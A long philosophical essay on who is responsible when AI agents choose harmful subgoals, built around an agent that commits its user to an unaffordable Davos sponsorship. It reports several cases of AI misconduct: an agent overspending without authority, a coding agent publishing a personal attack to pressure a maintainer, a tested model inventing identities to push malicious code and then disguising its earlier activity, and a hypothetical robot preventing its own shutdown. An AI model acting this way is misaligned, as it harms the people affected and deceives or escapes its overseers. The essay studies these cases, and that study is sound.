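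Yao asserts this more than argues for it, and someone who defines mental states by their function, as Nyholm and Köhler do, needn't accept it. On their approach, an agent that reliably did everything a partner's intentions would make it do would have those intentions. But an agent could easily do only some of these things. A partner who agrees to a budget on Monday should still be keeping to it on Thursday, and should say so if the money won't be enough. An agent that is responsive in conversation but forgets the budget overnight gives a false impression of partnership, whichever theory of mind is right.

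Yao's point about users doesn't depend on settling this. People who take an agent for a competent partner trust it with more and check it less. They may assume it knows about limits they never mentioned, as a colleague would, when it has only the instruction and its records. They may therefore give it more freedom than they would give a tool.

### Contracting the work out

Computer scientists developed their own theory of collaboration to build machines that can work with people. In *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (1996), Grosz and Kraus set out the SharedPlans model, which doesn't require a special kind of group intention. A group has a collaborative plan when its members mutually believe in a recipe, possibly incomplete, for the task. Each member must also intend that the group carry out the task and that the others succeed in their parts. As they fill in the plan, they also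 need an individual or joint plan for each part.

The theory's main example is a dinner. Kate will make an appetiser, Dan will make a lasagna, and they will make the dessert together. Kate has to believe that Dan has a recipe he can carry out, but she doesn't have to know what it is. This makes the theory well suited to AI agents, since a person who delegates a task rarely knows all the steps.

Grosz and Kraus distinguish intending to do something oneself from intending that something be the case. In their example, Kate intends to make the appetiser, and she also intends that Dan be able to make the lasagna. If the lasagna and the spinach squares she was considering both need their only suitable pan, she has to choose another appetiser, such as mushroom puffs. Dan doesn't have to order her to do this, because she is already committed to his success.

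Partners with that commitment can still ruin the meal through ignorance. If Kate doesn't know that the lasagna calls for mushrooms, she might use them all in her puffs. Grosz and Kraus accept this risk because partners who told each other every detail of their plans would spend far too much time communicating. Heyneman's agent might likewise have agreed to the sponsorship because it didn't know what he could afford.

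But Heyneman's arrangement looks more like what Grosz and Kraus call contracting out. Suppose Dan gets Tony to make the noodles in exchange for an evening's childcare. Dan must intend to make this offer and believe that it will get Tony to make them. He must also intend that Tony be able to do the job, so he can't knowingly do anything that would prevent it. But Tony needn't care whether the dinner succeeds, and Dan doesn't control how Tony makes the noodles. Grosz and Kraus say that contracting is not in itself collaborative. Heyneman similarly gave his agent a job and left it to form a plan that he neither saw nor controlled.

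Unlike Tony, who was working for an evening's childcare, the agent took every action, as far as we know, to get Heyneman into Davos. It therefore shared his larger goal more fully than many contractors would. But it seems to have lacked Kate's concern for whether her partner can do his part, which in Heyneman's case included paying the bill.

Grosz and Kraus also allow the limits on a larger plan to apply to the tasks within it. If dinner is at seven, Tony has to deliver the noodles in time for Dan to cook them. A spending limit could apply to an AI agent in the same way, but only if somebody tells the agent about it or it can find out another way.

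### Acting in someone's name

Unlike a noodle-maker, Heyneman's agent also made an agreement on his behalf. People often act through others like this, as when an owner sells a house through an estate agent. Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, analyses a proxy action as a combination of two events, in which the principal authorises the proxy to do something and the proxy does it. The authorisation gives the proxy a power that the principal already has, so someone who doesn't own a house can't authorise anybody to sell it.

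Garcia-Godinez regards the principal as the author of the action if the proxy stays within this power, and the proxy as the author if the proxy exceeds it. By "author" he means the party to whom the action properly belongs, who may not be the one who decided on it. For example, an estate agent might choose the wording of an advertisement, and the advertisement could still be the owner's.

Whether someone counts as the author of an action can depend on how we describe it. Garcia-Godinez imagines a company that authorises a spokesperson to announce a new policy but leaves the wording to her. If she uses derogatory language, the company has still announced the policy, but it may not be the author of that particular statement. We could also say that Heyneman sought a place at Davos through his agent but did not buy a sponsorship through it. This explains fairly well why the night's work seems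 to be his but the sponsorship, its most expensive result, does not.

Garcia-Godinez's conditions probably exclude the agent. A proxy must accept the role and act as an autonomous agent, and he says that a dog can't be its owner's proxy. An AI agent can say "I accept", but accepting this role means taking on obligations. Both parties may have to answer for a wrong they bring about together, and a proxy who exceeds its power may owe compensation for the damage. An AI agent has no money to pay it. The principal can still be liable for failing to supervise a proxy, so Heyneman wouldn't necessarily avoid liability.

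When Garcia-Godinez does mention AI, the proxy is a company. He imagines an IT firm contracted to implement an AI system, which then breaks data protection rules, and he thinks the firm has to compensate for the damage. Treating Tasklet as Heyneman's proxy would similarly identify a company that could explain the sponsorship and pay for it. But Tasklet sold him software that could negotiate, and it is doubtful that it thereby agreed to negotiate for him.

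## The view that no one is responsible for the subgoal

Nyholm and Köhler disagree about whether people use AI agents or act together with them, but both can usually identify a human who is responsible for the harm. Other philosophers think sometimes there is no such person. In those cases, the machine can't be responsible and the people around it neither controlled nor foresaw what it did, yet it seems wrong to dismiss the harm as bad luck.

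### A candle, a lift and a robot pet

Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts with ordinary machines. If you burn your house down with a candle, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias explains the difference by control. You know what a product will do from its manual or, in the case of candles, from common knowledge, so you can use it as you decide. When it does something else, you no longer have that control, and the manufacturer is responsible for the defect.

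This arrangement fails when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory. Suppose the lifts in an office tower learn traffic patterns by trial and error, and one day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. She misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. Nobody used the lifts wrongly. They have no defect in the usual sense, because anything that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will fall in the long run, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait.

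Matthias also imagines a robot pet that adjusts its walk to perform better. It discovers that galloping saves battery power, gallops around the flat and injures a child. Nobody had chosen galloping as the means to the harmless goal of saving power.

An agent built on a language model usually doesn't retrain itself while it works, so it isn't quite the kind of machine Matthias described. But nobody programmed its behaviour line by line either, and its next step may depend on an email its developers never saw.

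In a more disturbing case from Sparrow, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human who chose this means of winning a battle would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow thinks that blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home, and the commanding officer did not choose the target. We can't punish the aircraft either, because dismantling it would be a punishment only if it could suffer in a way that might move us to sympathy, or to remorse if we had dismantled the wrong one.

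### The argument and its premises

Matthias and Sparrow differ in the details, but their reasoning comes to roughly this:

1. The system chose the harmful step, but it is not a moral agent, so it is not responsible.
2. People are responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
3. Nobody who made or used the system had enough control or foresight.
4. So nobody is responsible.
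5. But somebody ought to be.

A coding agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer after he rejected its code. Its operator had given it the innocent goal of fixing bugs, and the agent may have written the attack to pressure the maintainer. It could also write him an apology, but most philosophers doubt that it could mean one. If the operator deleted the agent, the maintainer would hardly feel that anyone had been punished. So it is fairly safe to say that the system is not responsible.

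It also seems right that responsibility requires control and foresight, which is why we excuse the driver whose well-maintained brakes suddenly fail.

The claim that nobody had enough control is much weaker in this case. The operator didn't read the post, but he could have. He had reportedly told the agent to respond to comments and blog, and an agent free to write about its dealings with people may write something nasty about one of them. Nyholm would ask who was supervising it. *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* discusses the philosopher Königs's view that a genuine gap can arise only when the harm is not due to carelessness or malice, and that few real cases meet this condition.

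There may still be some harms for which no one is responsible. Suppose the operator had insisted on approving every blog post and the developers had tested the agent for abusive language, but the agent put a politely worded false accusation against a maintainer in the description of a code change, where nobody had thought to look. The maintainer's reputation would suffer even though everyone had taken reasonable care.

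Sparrow argues that somebody ought to be responsible for killings in war. He says that if nobody answers for a killing, we treat the dead like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why it happened. He accepts that accidents happen in war, but he objects to weapons that typically make it impossible to find anyone responsible. Matthias describes a NASA technician who loses a vehicle in a hole on Mars while steering it through a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is responsible for the loss, society pays for the vehicle, and there seems to be no need for anyone to be responsible. The false accusation falls somewhere between these cases. It wronged a particular person, as the bombing did, but a public correction can give him much of what he needs.

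Sparrow concludes that it is unethical to use such weapons, while Matthias thinks we won't give up learning machines, so morality and the law have to change. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do. This would give the relatives someone to address. But signing doesn't give that person any more control over the robots, so those who think blame requires control will say the signer has only volunteered to be treated as if he were to blame.

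### Paying for a harm and deserving blame

A victim may want money, or may want someone punished for what happened. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher argues that it is much easier to provide the money. Legislators can make companies pay for harm that was not their fault, make one party pay for what another did, or set up an insurance fund, and none of these requires anyone to deserve blame.

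Retributive punishment is different because its supporters think only people who deserve punishment should receive it. Danaher argues that when an agent causes harm, people look for someone to blame, and that robots will cause more and more harm. But robots lack the capacities that blame requires, and he thinks their makers usually won't deserve retribution either, because that takes an intention to harm, recklessness or gross negligence. He calls this mismatch a retribution gap. By his standard, an operator who was only slightly careless about an agent's blog posts would not deserve retribution, however angry the maintainer was.

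Danaher has reasonable evidence that people want retribution. People tend to see agency behind events that no agent caused, and in experiments they punish those who break a group's norms even when they lose something by doing so. Studies by the psychologists Carlsmith and Darley suggest that people base punishment more on how blameworthy the offender was than on whether it will deter others.

This doesn't show that somebody ought to be responsible. People sometimes kick a chair after stubbing a toe on it, even though the chair doesn't deserve it. Retributivists in particular should accept that if nobody deserves punishment, nobody should get it. Danaher's argument is about what happens when people want a culprit and there isn't one, and he doesn't claim that the gap urgently needs filling. His argument may explain why the last premise of the gap argument feels compelling even when it is false.

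### The lorry driver's answer

In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Maximilian Kiener rejects the idea that responsibility always requires control and foresight. He thinks harm caused by AI leaves us with too many responsible people rather than too few.

Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver who has taken every reasonable precaution runs over a child. He is not at fault, but if he shrugged and called it bad luck that had nothing to do with him, we would find him callous. Kiener thinks the driver owes the parents an answer, in which he acknowledges his part, explains what happened from his side and assures them that he took care. If everyone already knows he wasn't at fault, the answer can be as short as "I did my best, but I failed", as long as he also recognizes that he owes them an answer.

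Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. A person has it if they caused a harm and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. To support it, he draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason persists after you fail to act on it. If you can't take your children to the beach today as you should, you ought to take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. Drivers have a reason to avoid hitting people, and when they hit someone anyway, answering for it is part of the next best thing they can do. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what we expect from the driver and admits that the argument isn't conclusive. David Shoemaker, who writes on moral responsibility, holds that the driver is not answerable at all, because the accident doesn't reflect the driver's judgement.

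When a self-driving vehicle kills someone, many people may meet Kiener's conditions. Engineers wrote the control software, testers simulated unusual situations, compliance officers checked it against the standards, designers decided how often it should alert the user, and the user relied on it. Similarly, the maintainer could ask for an answer from the agent's operator and from the companies that built the agent and trained its model.

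This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the maintainer has nobody to turn to, but it doesn't much help someone who wants to know whom to blame, because Kiener allows a person to escape blame by showing that they took due care. Many people could therefore owe an answer even if nobody deserves resentment.

It is also unclear who meets the causal condition. The lorry driver hit the child himself, whereas the operator's instruction led to the attack only because an agent chose to write it. We wouldn't normally say that parents cause an insult that their adult son decides to deliver. If an AI agent's choice interrupts the causal chain in the same way, fewer people are answerable than Kiener thinks. But it would be strange if an operator who started the system that week and could have switched it off were not answerable, so Kiener is probably right about operators. His view is less obviously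 right about an engineer who worked on one component years earlier.

### Many people, or one company

Political theorists have long discussed the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a harm that nobody contributes enough to answer for it. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the responsibility gap in AI comes down either to this problem or to the question of whether groups can be responsible. We face the first if we insist on finding a responsible individual, and the second if we accept that a collective might be responsible. Which of these we face depends on what kind of agency we think the AI system has.

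A case from *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* suggests that the puzzle can arise without AI. After routine but sloppy maintenance, a ship sails on an approved route that is riskier than the alternatives. Defects in the ship and mistakes by the crew both contribute to a wreck that kills some of the crew. Under ordinary accounts of responsibility, no person or combination of people may be fully responsible for all of the harm. We might then blame the shipping company, as we might blame Tasklet for the Davos sponsorship.

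But there isn't always a company. The same paper describes a hypothetical case in which several people each work on part of a medical AI system in a garage incubator. None of them did enough to be responsible for its mistakes, and they are too loosely organised to be responsible as a group.

An AI system doesn't always have many contributors, either. Suppose one hobbyist designs, trains and runs a small agent on her own, and it does something harmful that she couldn't have predicted. If there is a responsibility gap here, the number of contributors can't explain it. However, the instrument view also looks strongest in this case, since she alone chose to run a machine she couldn't predict. This gives some support to Llorca Albareda, because the question of who is responsible seems much less puzzling when only one person is involved.

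### An older disagreement about blame

Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), trace the disagreement to a dispute that long predates AI. Most philosophers once assumed that capacities such as the ability to do otherwise determine whether a person is responsible, and that we should blame people accordingly. In 1962 Peter Strawson reversed this order, arguing that our practice of resenting, thanking and forgiving each other makes people responsible.

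A gap is possible if capacities come before the practice of holding people responsible, because we may want to blame someone and find that nobody meets the conditions. If the practice comes first, our readiness to hold the operator responsible helps make him responsible. Oimann and Tollon sorted seven authors by their assumptions and found that all those who believe in the gap, including Sparrow, put capacities first, while those who deny it are divided.

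The obvious objection to putting the practice of blame first is that if most people began to blame toddlers, toddlers still wouldn't be responsible. Strawson's followers usually reply that blame must also be fitting. But they then have to explain why it is fitting to resent an operator for a post he didn't control, which is hard to do without appealing to control again. Oimann and Tollon take no side on whether responsibility gaps exist. If they are right, learning more about AI agents won't settle that question, because people who agree on all the facts could still disagree about blame.

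Even a real gap may not be worth filling. *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* takes filling a gap to mean that someone who isn't fully responsible does what a responsible person would do, such as accepting blame, paying or apologising. We should fill a gap, the paper proposes, only if six conditions hold:

- the circumstances threaten more than trivial harm;
- the gap is unavoidable, or we have reasons to permit it;
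- someone can still do something about the harm;
- doing so would achieve something that we want from responsibility, such as compensation;
- there are reasons to call on a particular person;
- nothing else would achieve it.

The false accusation in the code change probably meets these conditions. It harmed the maintainer's reputation, the operator can withdraw it, and his correction would do more good than a stranger's. The half-hour wait for a lift might not meet them, especially if the building's insurance covers the loss.

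### Who could have ruled the harm out

Instead of asking who deserves blame, we can ask who could have made sure that the harm didn't happen. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, study agents who act one after another, each knowing what the earlier ones did. They count an agent as responsible for a bad outcome if the outcome occurs and the agent had an action that would have prevented it whatever the later agents did. If γ stands for "no harm occurs" and aᵢ for the action of agent i, then agent i is responsible when γ is false but, given the earlier actions, this is true:

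∃aᵢ ∀aᵢ₊₁ … ∀aₙ γ

In this sense, an agent is responsible for a bad outcome if it could have taken an action that would have prevented the harm whatever actions came later. A gap is a bad outcome for which no agent is responsible, and diffusion is a bad outcome for which more than one agent is responsible.

The order in which agents act can affect who is responsible. Ann, Bob and Charles enter a dance competition that will disqualify them unless a woman and a man wear the same colour. If they dress independently, none of them can guarantee a match, so a disqualification leaves a responsibility gap. If the men dress first, Ann can always match one of them, and she alone is responsible if she doesn't. If Ann dresses first, either man can match her, so there is no gap, but there is diffusion. Taking turns never removes existing diffusion, because anyone who could have prevented the harm without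 knowing the others' choices can still do so.

Now suppose the harm is a bill Heyneman can't pay. He first chooses whether to block or allow payments, and his agent then chooses whether to buy the sponsorship. If he allows payments and the agent buys it, both are responsible, which is called diffusion, because either could have prevented the purchase.

Suppose instead that the software has no payment block. He can ask for a speaking slot or for meetings, but the agent can buy a sponsorship either way. Nothing he asks for can prevent the bill, so only the agent is responsible. There is no formal responsibility gap, but there may well be a moral one, since the agent isn't a moral agent and the definition doesn't require it to be. Jiang and Naumov suggest that for now owners and manufacturers should probably take over artificial agents' responsibility. In this case the manufacturer is the better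 candidate, because it left out the block.

The answer also depends on which options we count. Heyneman could have avoided the bill by not using the agent. If we count that option, he is responsible again, which is roughly what the instrument view holds.

In a third version, Heyneman can either set a limit of 1,000 francs, which the agent might ignore, or tell it to get him a place at any price. Every place on sale costs more than he has, and the agent can't refuse an order. If he says "at any price", the bill is certain. But he had no option that guaranteed safety, and the agent has none by the time it acts, so formally nobody is responsible. Most of us would hold Heyneman responsible, because he made the harm inevitable. Jiang and Naumov find the same pattern in American states where a prisoner escapes execution only if both a clemency board and the governor agree. They note that one could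 hold each responsible for making the execution certain, but that is a different definition from the one they study. So a formal gap doesn't always mean that nobody is to blame.

Their proofs show that, with two movers, there is never a gap if the human has an option that guarantees safety. In that case, diffusion is impossible only if each of his options settles whether the harm occurs, leaving the agent no say in it. If he has no option that guarantees safety, but the agent always has a safe move left, the agent alone is responsible for every harm. A payment block therefore closes the gap, but a user who leaves it off shares responsibility with any agent that could have declined. He can avoid sharing responsibility only by deciding for himself whether the harm occurs, which means not delegating that decision.

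The rule is simple to state but difficult to check when each party has many possible actions. Jiang and Naumov prove that checking whether an arrangement is free of diffusion is Π₂-complete, which roughly means it is as hard as any question of the form "for every choice here, is there a choice there that works?" Checking for gaps is Π₃-complete, which adds another "for every" at the end. Surprisingly, checking that an arrangement has neither problem is only Π₂-complete. Unless P equals NP, no efficient method solves any of these problems in general. Ruling out diffusion is this hard even with two agents. A developer therefore can't expect to test arbitrary arrangements until one is safe, and would do better to design a simple one.

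### A recruiter who could have said no

A person can have all the control these definitions require without thinking about what she is approving. Luke Walton's preprint *The Decision No One Authored* (2026) describes a recruiter who uses an AI system to rank job applicants. The system learned to predict "high performers" from the firm's past hiring. The recruiter can overrule it whenever she likes, and the firm knows who signed off on each decision. But nobody at the firm asked whether a "high performer", as the system measures it, is what they should want in this job.

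Walton calls this an answerability gap. Matthias worried that no human would be closely enough connected to the outcome. Here many people are connected to it, but an act of judgement is missing. Walton treats control as a person's power over how the system operates, and authorship as judgement about the standards that the decision rests on. This is more demanding than the usual idea of authorship. A recruiter who compares the top two candidates and picks one has chosen by her own reasoning, but Walton would say that she hasn't fully authored the decision if she merely inherited the idea of merit behind it.

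He thinks people have to judge what the system is for, what counts as a good result, how to check the results, whether to act on each one, and whether to endorse its final form. A doctor who uses AI to draft her clinical notes can do all of this. She wants an accurate record, she has adopted the standards set by her profession, and she compares the draft with what happened in the room before she signs it. She doesn't need to rethink the purpose and the standards every time, but she does need to think afresh when she checks and signs each note.

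By this test, Heyneman authored very little of the sponsorship. He chose the purpose, but nobody seems to have decided how much a place at Davos was worth to him, and nobody checked the agreement before the agent accepted it. He would have authored little more of it if the agent had woken him at three in the morning and he had pressed "approve" without reading. Walton is right that such approval adds almost nothing except someone to blame.

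Walton's standard is hard to apply to an agent that takes dozens of steps per request. He accepts automating execution, but a subgoal such as "reach terms with this man" is partly execution and partly a decision that matters. Nobody can judge every subgoal afresh, so users and developers have to pick out the steps that deserve it. Walton also thinks something is missing when a system sorts support requests by a standard that everybody accepts but nobody has considered. It is hard to see whom this wrongs, at least until the standard stops working.

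Walton has a business interest in the subject. He founded Surmado, which builds AI-orchestration systems for small businesses, and could benefit if customers come to see responsible use as a matter of good design. He discloses this and says his diagnosis also applies to his own company's work. His argument rests on imagined cases rather than data from his customers, so readers can judge it for themselves.

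### Agents that pass work to other agents

An agent can also hand its subgoals to other agents, which then choose subgoals of their own. If a coordinating agent had divided up Heyneman's request, one agent might have looked for contacts, another negotiated and a third tracked his money. The negotiator might have agreed to a price, assuming the third agent had checked it, while the third agent waited for someone to ask.

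Srinivasan and colleagues, in *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), studied why teams of AI agents can act less safely than a single agent. On software and consulting tasks, they traced much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, in which agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems. They found that group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help, but naming a safety lead did, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification.

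Here diffusion is a pattern of behaviour, while for Jiang and Naumov it is a fact about who could have prevented a harm. The two kinds of diffusion can make each other worse. If three agents could each have stopped a payment, there were three chances to prevent it, but each agent may have been less likely to check because of the other two. This can happen even if none of them is a moral agent.

The gap argument is somewhat stronger when systems hand subgoals to one another, since a person can hardly foresee a step that an agent chose several handovers away from the original request. But people who build teams of agents can foresee that the agents may leave the checking to each other, and they can name a safety lead or publish a safety specification in advance. If they do neither and the agents agree to something ruinous, being unable to predict which agent would do it is a weak excuse.

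## The view that the system itself makes the decision

If a human assistant had agreed to the sponsorship overnight, most people would say that the assistant made the decision. According to the fourth position, Heyneman's AI agent made the decision in the same way, even if nobody can blame it, because the only practical reasoning that settled on the sponsorship took place in the agent.

### What makes something an agent

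Köhler's three conditions for agency are representing the world, having a goal and being able to act on both. They come from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who set them out in 2011. Köhler assumes a functionalist theory of mind, on which a state counts as a belief or a goal because of the job it does. For example, a belief that there is beer in the fridge is a state that seeing the beer typically produces, and that leads someone who wants a beer to open the fridge.

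Heyneman's agent represented the world in its growing record of emails and search results, and its goal in the instruction and any subgoals it had written down. If the businessman had withdrawn his offer, a working agent would have written to someone else, while a mail-merge program would still have sent the next letter on its list.

Köhler admits that these conditions are easy to meet, but people already rely on something like them when they say that a company decided to close a factory. Fourie (2026) explains in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* that List regards firms, courts and states as real agents because we can't make sense of their behaviour without treating them as goal-directed. A company has no brain of its own, so it is hard to see why an AI agent would need one to make decisions.

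Wong (2025) complains that much of the literature assumes that artificial systems can act, without asking how that is possible. The word "agent" encourages this assumption. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, notes that AI researchers often use the word without presupposing subjectivity or much moral responsibility, while philosophers usually mean something more. So when an engineer calls a program an agent, that doesn't show that the program makes decisions.

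Not everyone accepts the functionalist argument. Enactivists, who ground agency in the organisation of living things, think that an agent must mark its own boundaries, have norms that come from its own conditions of existence, and actively regulate its interactions with its surroundings. A bacterium swimming towards food plausibly meets these conditions, but Heyneman's agent does not, since its survival did not depend on Davos. *Transforming Agency* (2024) similarly denies that the models behind such systems are agents and describes them as language automata instead. However, anyone who thinks that a company can decide to close a factory will find it difficult to insist that making a decision requires a living body.

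Even if the system is an agent, it may not have chosen the sponsorship for a reason. A dog is an agent, but it hasn't decided to break a vase when its tail knocks one off a table.

### Acting in order to bring something about

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines the intention with which an agent acts, as when someone writes with the intention of finishing a paper. This definition concerns the reason for a particular action, whereas Bratman is mainly interested in commitments about the future. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to produce that outcome.

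In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were certain to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were certain to burn anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so destroying the car is a side effect, even though he knows it will happen.

The definition also covers means. A robot that fetches coffee has to get beans, run the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching it off before it finishes. It could skip any of these steps if the result were certain without its help, so it intends all three, including stopping people from switching it off.

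To apply the definition to Heyneman's case with invented numbers, suppose the agent gives a place at Davos a value of 10 and a debt Heyneman can't pay a value of −3. A sponsorship is certain to get him the place but leaves him in debt, so it is worth 10 − 3 = 7. Sending more emails costs nothing and has a one-in-five chance of getting him a place, so it is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2. The agent chooses the sponsorship. To find out what it intended, we suppose that one result of the sponsorship will happen even if the agent only sends emails, and check whether emailing is then worth at least 7.

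| What happens even if the agent only sends emails | Value of emailing | Does the agent intend this result? |
|---|---|---|
| Heyneman gets a place | 10 | Yes, as the goal |
| Heyneman becomes a sponsor, and so gets both the place and the debt | 10 − 3 = 7 | Yes, as a means |
| Heyneman falls into debt | 2 − 3 = −1 | No, it is a side effect |

So the agent intended to make Heyneman a sponsor but did not intend to put him in debt, although it foresaw both.

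The general condition is:

E_π[U] ≤ E_π′[U*]

Here π is what the agent does, π′ is an alternative, and U is the value of the result to the agent. U* is the value when a set of outcomes Y turns out as it would have under π, in a set of circumstances W. The left side is the expected value of π, and the right side is the expected value of π′ with the guarantee added.

Y can contain several outcomes because people often act for several reasons. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to get a tax deduction, and none of these reasons would have been enough on its own. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list. To keep that from counting as one of her aims, Ward and colleagues require that Y contain nothing unnecessary. They require the same of W, which rules out lucky results. In the one case in five where emails alone would have got Heyneman his place, the agent did not intentionally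 cause him to get it by buying the sponsorship, because he would have got it anyway.

Ward and colleagues also prove that an intended outcome must lie on a causal path from the agent's decision to something that affects its score. But not every outcome on such a path is intended. Heyneman's debt lies on one, since it lowers the score, but the agent has no reason to bring it about.

### Looking for intentions in behaviour

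Nobody can read these values directly off a language model, so Ward and colleagues offer a second definition that relies only on behaviour. The test is to guarantee an outcome and see whether the system changes what it does. They prove that the two definitions agree if the system responds optimally to every change in its environment and switches behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

They apply this test to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin in front of it, it still went to the far right, so getting the coin does not fully explain what it did. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, did change course, which suggests that it intended to get the coin.

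Ward and colleagues then tested GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural definition, it had intended to get the user to seek help. In another test, the researchers told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana" and explained that the user would say it only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 hinted at monkeys until the user mentioned one, and then moved on to bananas.

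The monkey test is weak evidence that a system can author its own subgoals, because the prompt practically supplied the subgoal. Fourie describes better evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute was testing the cyber-security abilities of Mythos 5, an unreleased Anthropic model. To reach its assigned goal, the model researched the maintainers of a piece of software, invented several identities and tried to manipulate a maintainer into approving malicious code. When someone challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Fourie calls this anecdotal evidence of instrumental goals, which nobody programs in but which help a system reach its assigned goal.

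Someone with the log of Heyneman's agent could run a similar test by restoring the agent to the moment before it accepted the sponsorship and adding a message confirming that Heyneman already had a place at Davos. If the agent then turned the sponsorship down, it had probably accepted it the first time to get Heyneman that place.

Testing whether the agent meant to put Heyneman in debt would be harder. Suppose the tester adds a message that he already owes 24,000 francs he can't pay, and the agent backs out. By the behavioural definition, it had intended to put him in debt. But much more likely, the message made it take his finances into account. Ward and colleagues found a similar problem when GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive. When the user added "I already know how to make C-4", it refused. Either GPT-4 hadn't connected the text with explosives before, or the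 new sentence changed how it weighed being helpful against being harmless. Neither explanation requires that it intended the user to learn to make explosives. A tester would therefore need to try many messages, and even then the result would depend on whether the tester and the system understand the situation the same way.

### Goals that might not last the night

Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue in *Position* that agents built on language models aren't agents in the normal sense, because it is hard to say what makes one the same agent from one moment to the next. The underlying model keeps no memory between calls and can give different answers to the same question. A small change in wording can lead to a very different result, and the model interacts with the world only through text.

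In their view, adding a memory doesn't solve this, because the memory is just more text for the model to read. The model may contradict it, or give an earlier commitment less weight as the record grows. Two agents can also run on the same model and share part of their memory, which makes it unclear where one agent ends and the other begins.

These problems matter for authorship, because if Heyneman's agent had lost track of his goal halfway through the night, its last few emails would hardly have been part of a plan to get him into Davos. But a system can be the author of a single decision without having a lasting personality, as long as the goal guides the steps that lead to the decision. Agents can now finish software tasks that take a person about a week, which they could hardly do if they kept losing track of their goals. The best candidate for the author is the running system, made up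 of the model, its scaffold and its record, rather than the model alone, which may be serving thousands of other customers.

Randomness is not a serious problem either. If we reran the night ten times and the agent bought the sponsorship in three of them, it would still have chosen the sponsorship in those three. Sensitivity to wording is more troubling. Suppose the agent buys a sponsorship when Heyneman writes "get me into Davos" but asks him first when he writes "help me get into Davos". His wording then explains much of the outcome, but the sponsorship still isn't his decision, because he didn't know the wording mattered. Such sensitivity does, however, make the agent look less like someone weighing options. Perrier and Bennett recommend measuring how stable each system is before and during use, which would also help show how far its choices are its own.

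### Whether agency belongs to the system at all

*Agents without Agency*, by Timaite and Castelle, draws on sociology and anthropology to argue that it is a mistake to look for agency inside the machine, because agency is something people attribute to one another and makes no sense apart from accountability. The paper borrows a scheme that divides agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility covers controlling one's behaviour, composing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react. Accountability covers being open to praise or blame, having a right to act, and having duties.

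They compared six definitions of agents from AI research in the mid-1990s. All six included control and composition, but only one included any element of accountability, namely obligation. They think current talk of "increasingly agentic" models repeats this mistake. To show what is missing, they ask whether a user would blame an AI agent, consider it answerable for what it did, or give it a present and expect one in return.

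Heyneman's agent has a fair amount of flexibility but little or no accountability, so by Timaite and Castelle's standard it isn't an agent. It could produce an explanation the next morning, but they point out that a model's explanations may have little to do with what produced its earlier output.

This disagreement is partly about the word "agency". Authorship, as defined here, requires only something like flexibility and is deliberately kept separate from responsibility. Someone who reserves "agency" for accountable beings can still ask which part of the arrangement chose a sponsorship over another round of emails, and the answer will still be the software.

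Timaite and Castelle are more persuasive about why companies like to talk this way. They warn of "agency washing", in which a company avoids liability by pointing to its AI agent. Tasklet would certainly benefit if people accepted "the agent decided" as a full explanation. That is a good reason to ask what else Tasklet did, but the agent may still have made the decision.

### Choosing the end and the means together

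Many people describe delegation to an AI agent as the human setting the end and the system picking the means. This fits Bratman's theory well, since forming an intention ends deliberation about whether to pursue something and starts deliberation about how. *Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a 2026 conference abstract, argues that planning doesn't work this way.

The argument draws on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns what its actions are worth by comparing results with expectations. Some agents also learn a model of how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another. They can then plan by simulating a series of actions and adding up what they expect to gain. In two-stage experiments, a person's first choice affects which options are likely to appear in the second stage. People who plan with such a model should change their first choice when the odds or the later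 rewards change, and researchers often find that they do.

The abstract concludes that planning is itself deliberation, carried out by simulating the outcomes of future decisions. A planner cannot settle the value of an end before thinking about means, because that value depends on what the planner would have to do to achieve the end. So the planner selects ends and means together.

Suppose a place at Davos is worth 5,000 francs to Heyneman, and travel costs 1,000. If an organiser offers him a free place on a panel, going leaves him 4,000 francs better off. If he has to pay for a 24,000-franc sponsorship, going leaves him 20,000 francs worse off, and he should stay at home. On this account, he chose Davos on the assumption that there was a fairly cheap way in. When the agent accepted the sponsorship, it picked a means and also, in effect, decided that Davos was worth 24,000 francs.

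If that is right, the formula divides one decision between two parties, neither of whom has done the whole calculation. Heyneman knew roughly what Davos was worth to him but not what it would cost. The agent learned the cost but may not have known what he could afford. The agent would then have chosen more than a subgoal, since it also decided whether to pursue the goal at that price.

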